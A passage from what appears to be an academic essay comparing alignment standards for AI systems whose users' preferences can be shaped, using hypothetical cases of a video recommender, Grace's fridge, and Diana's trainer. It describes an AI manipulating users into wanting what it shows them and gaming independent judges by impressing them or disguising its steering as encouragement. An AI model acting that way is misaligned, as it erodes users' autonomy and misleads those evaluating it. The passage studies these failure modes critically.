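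*Constructive Alignment*, which builds on the DR-MDP, tries to combine several standards. One of its constraints, reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events when judging it by their final preferences. This constraint has the same weakness as final reward. If the recommender shows Bob conspiracy videos at every step, he ends up wanting exactly that, so his dissatisfaction is zero. The constraint on factual error would still exclude those videos, but it wouldn't exclude persuading Grace not to mind a noisy fridge, because she knows all the facts. Limits on the amount of influence could exclude that persuasion, but only if the designer set them low enough and chose a suitable baseline. *Constructive Alignment* leaves those choices open and describes its constraints as one possible set.

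Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest judging an AI by the standards of its role instead of by one person's preferences. For a general assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what the person wants, helps them make informed choices, and lets their values develop without manipulating or restricting them. Judging by role could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's even if their ratings stayed identical, because a trainer's job includes encouraging reluctant clients, while a video service's job doesn't include converting viewers to conspiracy theories.

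If independent people judge the trainer by such standards, it can't raise its score just by making Diana easier to please. It could still try to impress the judges, as chatbots do with paid raters, or present its steering as ordinary encouragement. The trainer's role also doesn't fully determine what the standards should be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say values should change through "normatively acceptable" processes, which leaves open what makes a process acceptable. They expect society to decide such standards collectively. For Diana's trainer, the standards would have to cover how often it may ask again after she says no, whether it may play on her guilt, and when her refusals mean she no longer wants a trainer.
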